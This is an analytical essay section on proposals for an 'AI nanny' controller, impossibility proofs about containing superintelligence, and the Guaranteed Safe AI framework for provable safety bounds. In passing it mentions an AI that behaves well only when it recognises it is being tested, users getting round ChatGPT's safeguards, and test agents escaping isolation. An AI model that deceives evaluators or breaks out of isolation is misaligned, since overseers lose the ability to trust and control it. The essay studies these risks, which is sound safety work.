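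### Whether a weaker machine would be easier to control

Goertzel's case depends on the nanny being much easier to build than a superintelligence that improves itself and stays friendly. According to Turchin and colleagues, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making the nanny safe would require solving almost all the same problems. Its designers would have to state precisely what they wanted, get the machine to adopt those goals, and make sure it kept them once it was stronger than its designers.

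Some people think the nanny would be even harder. Althaus (2011) shared Goertzel's proposal on the forum LessWrong in *LINK*, and Vladimir Nesov replied that the usual difficulties apply to the nanny about as strongly, and that its designers also want it to grant one particular wish. Goertzel found this implausible. He said that keeping the same goals through radical self-improvement raises unsolved philosophical problems, whereas the nanny is "merely" a very large engineering project.

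He has a point about self-improvement. A machine that does not rewrite itself is easier to study, because what engineers learn about it today should still be true next year. But the nanny would have to be clever enough to outwit anyone trying to build a rival, and that cleverness would also make it hard to correct.

Turchin and colleagues accept the objection for a nanny as intelligent as Goertzel's, but not for weaker ones. They describe four levels of intelligence:

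| Level | What the nanny is | Where most of the danger probably lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban | The people who run it |
| 2 | A large international system that relies on stored knowledge more than reasoning | The people who run it, and errors in its data |
| 3 | A police force of many narrow AIs | The people who run it, and faults that the AIs share |
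| 4 | Goertzel's machine, far above human intelligence | The machine's own goals |

The last column is an inference from how much each nanny would decide for itself. Turchin and colleagues hope to find a system between the extremes, strong enough to control AI research but weak enough for people to control. Such a system would only have to find the people and computers that could produce a superintelligence, early enough for someone to stop them, and would not have to defeat a superintelligence itself.

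Using a narrow AI as the nanny reduces the risk that the machine will disobey its operators, but increases the risk that they will use it to stage a coup. Operators gain power as the machine decides less, and they would control a surveillance system that covered the whole world. Turchin worried that corrupt officials might use it for private gain, and that a centralized system could fail to notice problems at its own centre.

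### Proof that no program can check all others

A mathematical proof might put a bound on an AI controller's risk of failure, because software, unlike a government, follows exact rules. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) tried to show in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that no such proof of safety is possible. Their argument, which a journal published in 2021, builds on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever.

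1. Suppose somebody has a perfect checker, which always says correctly whether a program will harm humans.
2. Take any harmless program, and write a new one that first runs it and then, if it ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms humans if, and only if, the original program stops.
4. The perfect checker could therefore tell whether any program stops. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

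The proof is sound, but it applies only to a checker that gives the right answer for every program. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about controlling advanced systems, also notes that the result holds "only for arbitrary programs". Engineers who build a controller can choose a program they know how to analyse.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping a machine when it would do harm and allowing it to act otherwise. A more cautious checker could block every action that it failed to prove safe. It would block some harmless actions too, but that might be acceptable for a machine with power over the whole world.

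Their own example of a very hard problem has since illustrated the difference between solving a problem in general and solving one instance of it. A "busy beaver" is a tiny program that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. No general method can recognize busy beavers of every size. In 2016 the record holder with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other five-state machines had behaviour that nobody had fully analysed. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases and proved that the record could not be beaten.

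Alfonseca and colleagues considered proofs about restricted programs, which engineers use for tasks such as train scheduling. They argued that such proofs would be useless for a superintelligence, because it must be able to run any program and take the state of the whole world as its input. This is a serious difficulty for Goertzel's nanny, which would run much of the world, but less so for a system that only compares electricity use with a register of licensed data centres.

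The same mathematics limits what the controller could know about other people's AI. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that no general procedure could determine whether an arbitrary program is superintelligent, so inspectors would never have a perfect test for forbidden software. They could avoid the problem by limiting something easier to measure, such as the number of chips a developer may use.

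### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the most ambitious plan for proving that a particular AI is safe. Their 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. An AI system is "guaranteed safe" in their sense if it comes with a quantitative guarantee, which three components produce together:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, including what people are unsure about.
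- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and gives evidence that others can check.

The strongest guarantee is a proof that the AI will always meet the specification. A weaker one is a reliable upper limit on the probability that the AI will violate it, which is what the founders of a controller would need. If neither is available, developers could settle for an estimate of this limit that becomes more accurate with more computing power.

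Dalrymple and colleagues believe that tests alone will never be enough for very capable AI. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Testers can also miss a fault that someone hid deliberately. The most worrying case is an AI that recognizes when it is being tested and behaves well only then. Any conclusion from tests also depends on real use resembling the tests, and a controller would change the world enough to make that doubtful.

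AI has been compared with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. This is encouraging, but engineers also learned from the bridges that collapsed, and humanity might not survive the first failure of an AI controller.

Each component would be much harder to build for a controller than for most machines. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to safety, and it should overestimate the danger where it cannot be exact. A model for a medical device has to represent a patient, while a model for a controller has to represent governments, markets, inventors and the people who will try to deceive it. The specification needs an exact definition of harm, but people disagree about whether closing a laboratory that might have cured a disease harms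 anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, and say that society should ideally decide collectively which risks are acceptable.

A proof also holds only as far as the world model is accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that a proof limits the chance of failure to 0.1%, but there is a 15% chance that the model omits something important, and a 30% chance of failure if it does. The total risk is then about 4.6%, nearly all of it from the possible omission. That is well below the main example's break-even figure of 11%, but only just below the break-even figure of 5% that applies if a bad controller is much worse than extinction.

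Some ideas for making an AI nanny safe conflict with the need to inspect it. Turchin and colleagues suggest building one from many opaque neural networks, so that it would have trouble improving itself. But the same opacity may make it just as hard for inspectors to understand how the nanny works.

### How far present methods are from a bound

Nobody appears to have produced a guarantee of this kind for a general-purpose AI. Developers still rely mainly on tests, and none appears to have published a justified upper limit on the probability that its most capable model would misuse power within a stated period.

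The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how far these methods are from such a ceiling. OpenAI had meant to isolate its test agents from one another but failed. Isolation is a far simpler requirement than never harming humanity, and it is fairly easy to state exactly, which makes it a natural subject for a proof. If a leading developer can fail to enforce it in its own test, it is too early to claim that an AI with power over every country has, say, a 0.1% yearly risk of failure.

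Engineers may be able to prove things about the simple parts around an AI long before they can prove much about the AI itself. Dalrymple and colleagues apply their definition to whole systems, of which the AI is only one part. Engineers could therefore try to prove that the AI can act on the world only through a single gate, and that the gate passes only messages from a short approved list. For Turchin's AI police, the list might contain little more than a request that human inspectors visit a certain data centre. Goertzel's nanny would have to command robots, prevent inventions and help to end disease and scarcity, and nobody could write a short list for those tasks.
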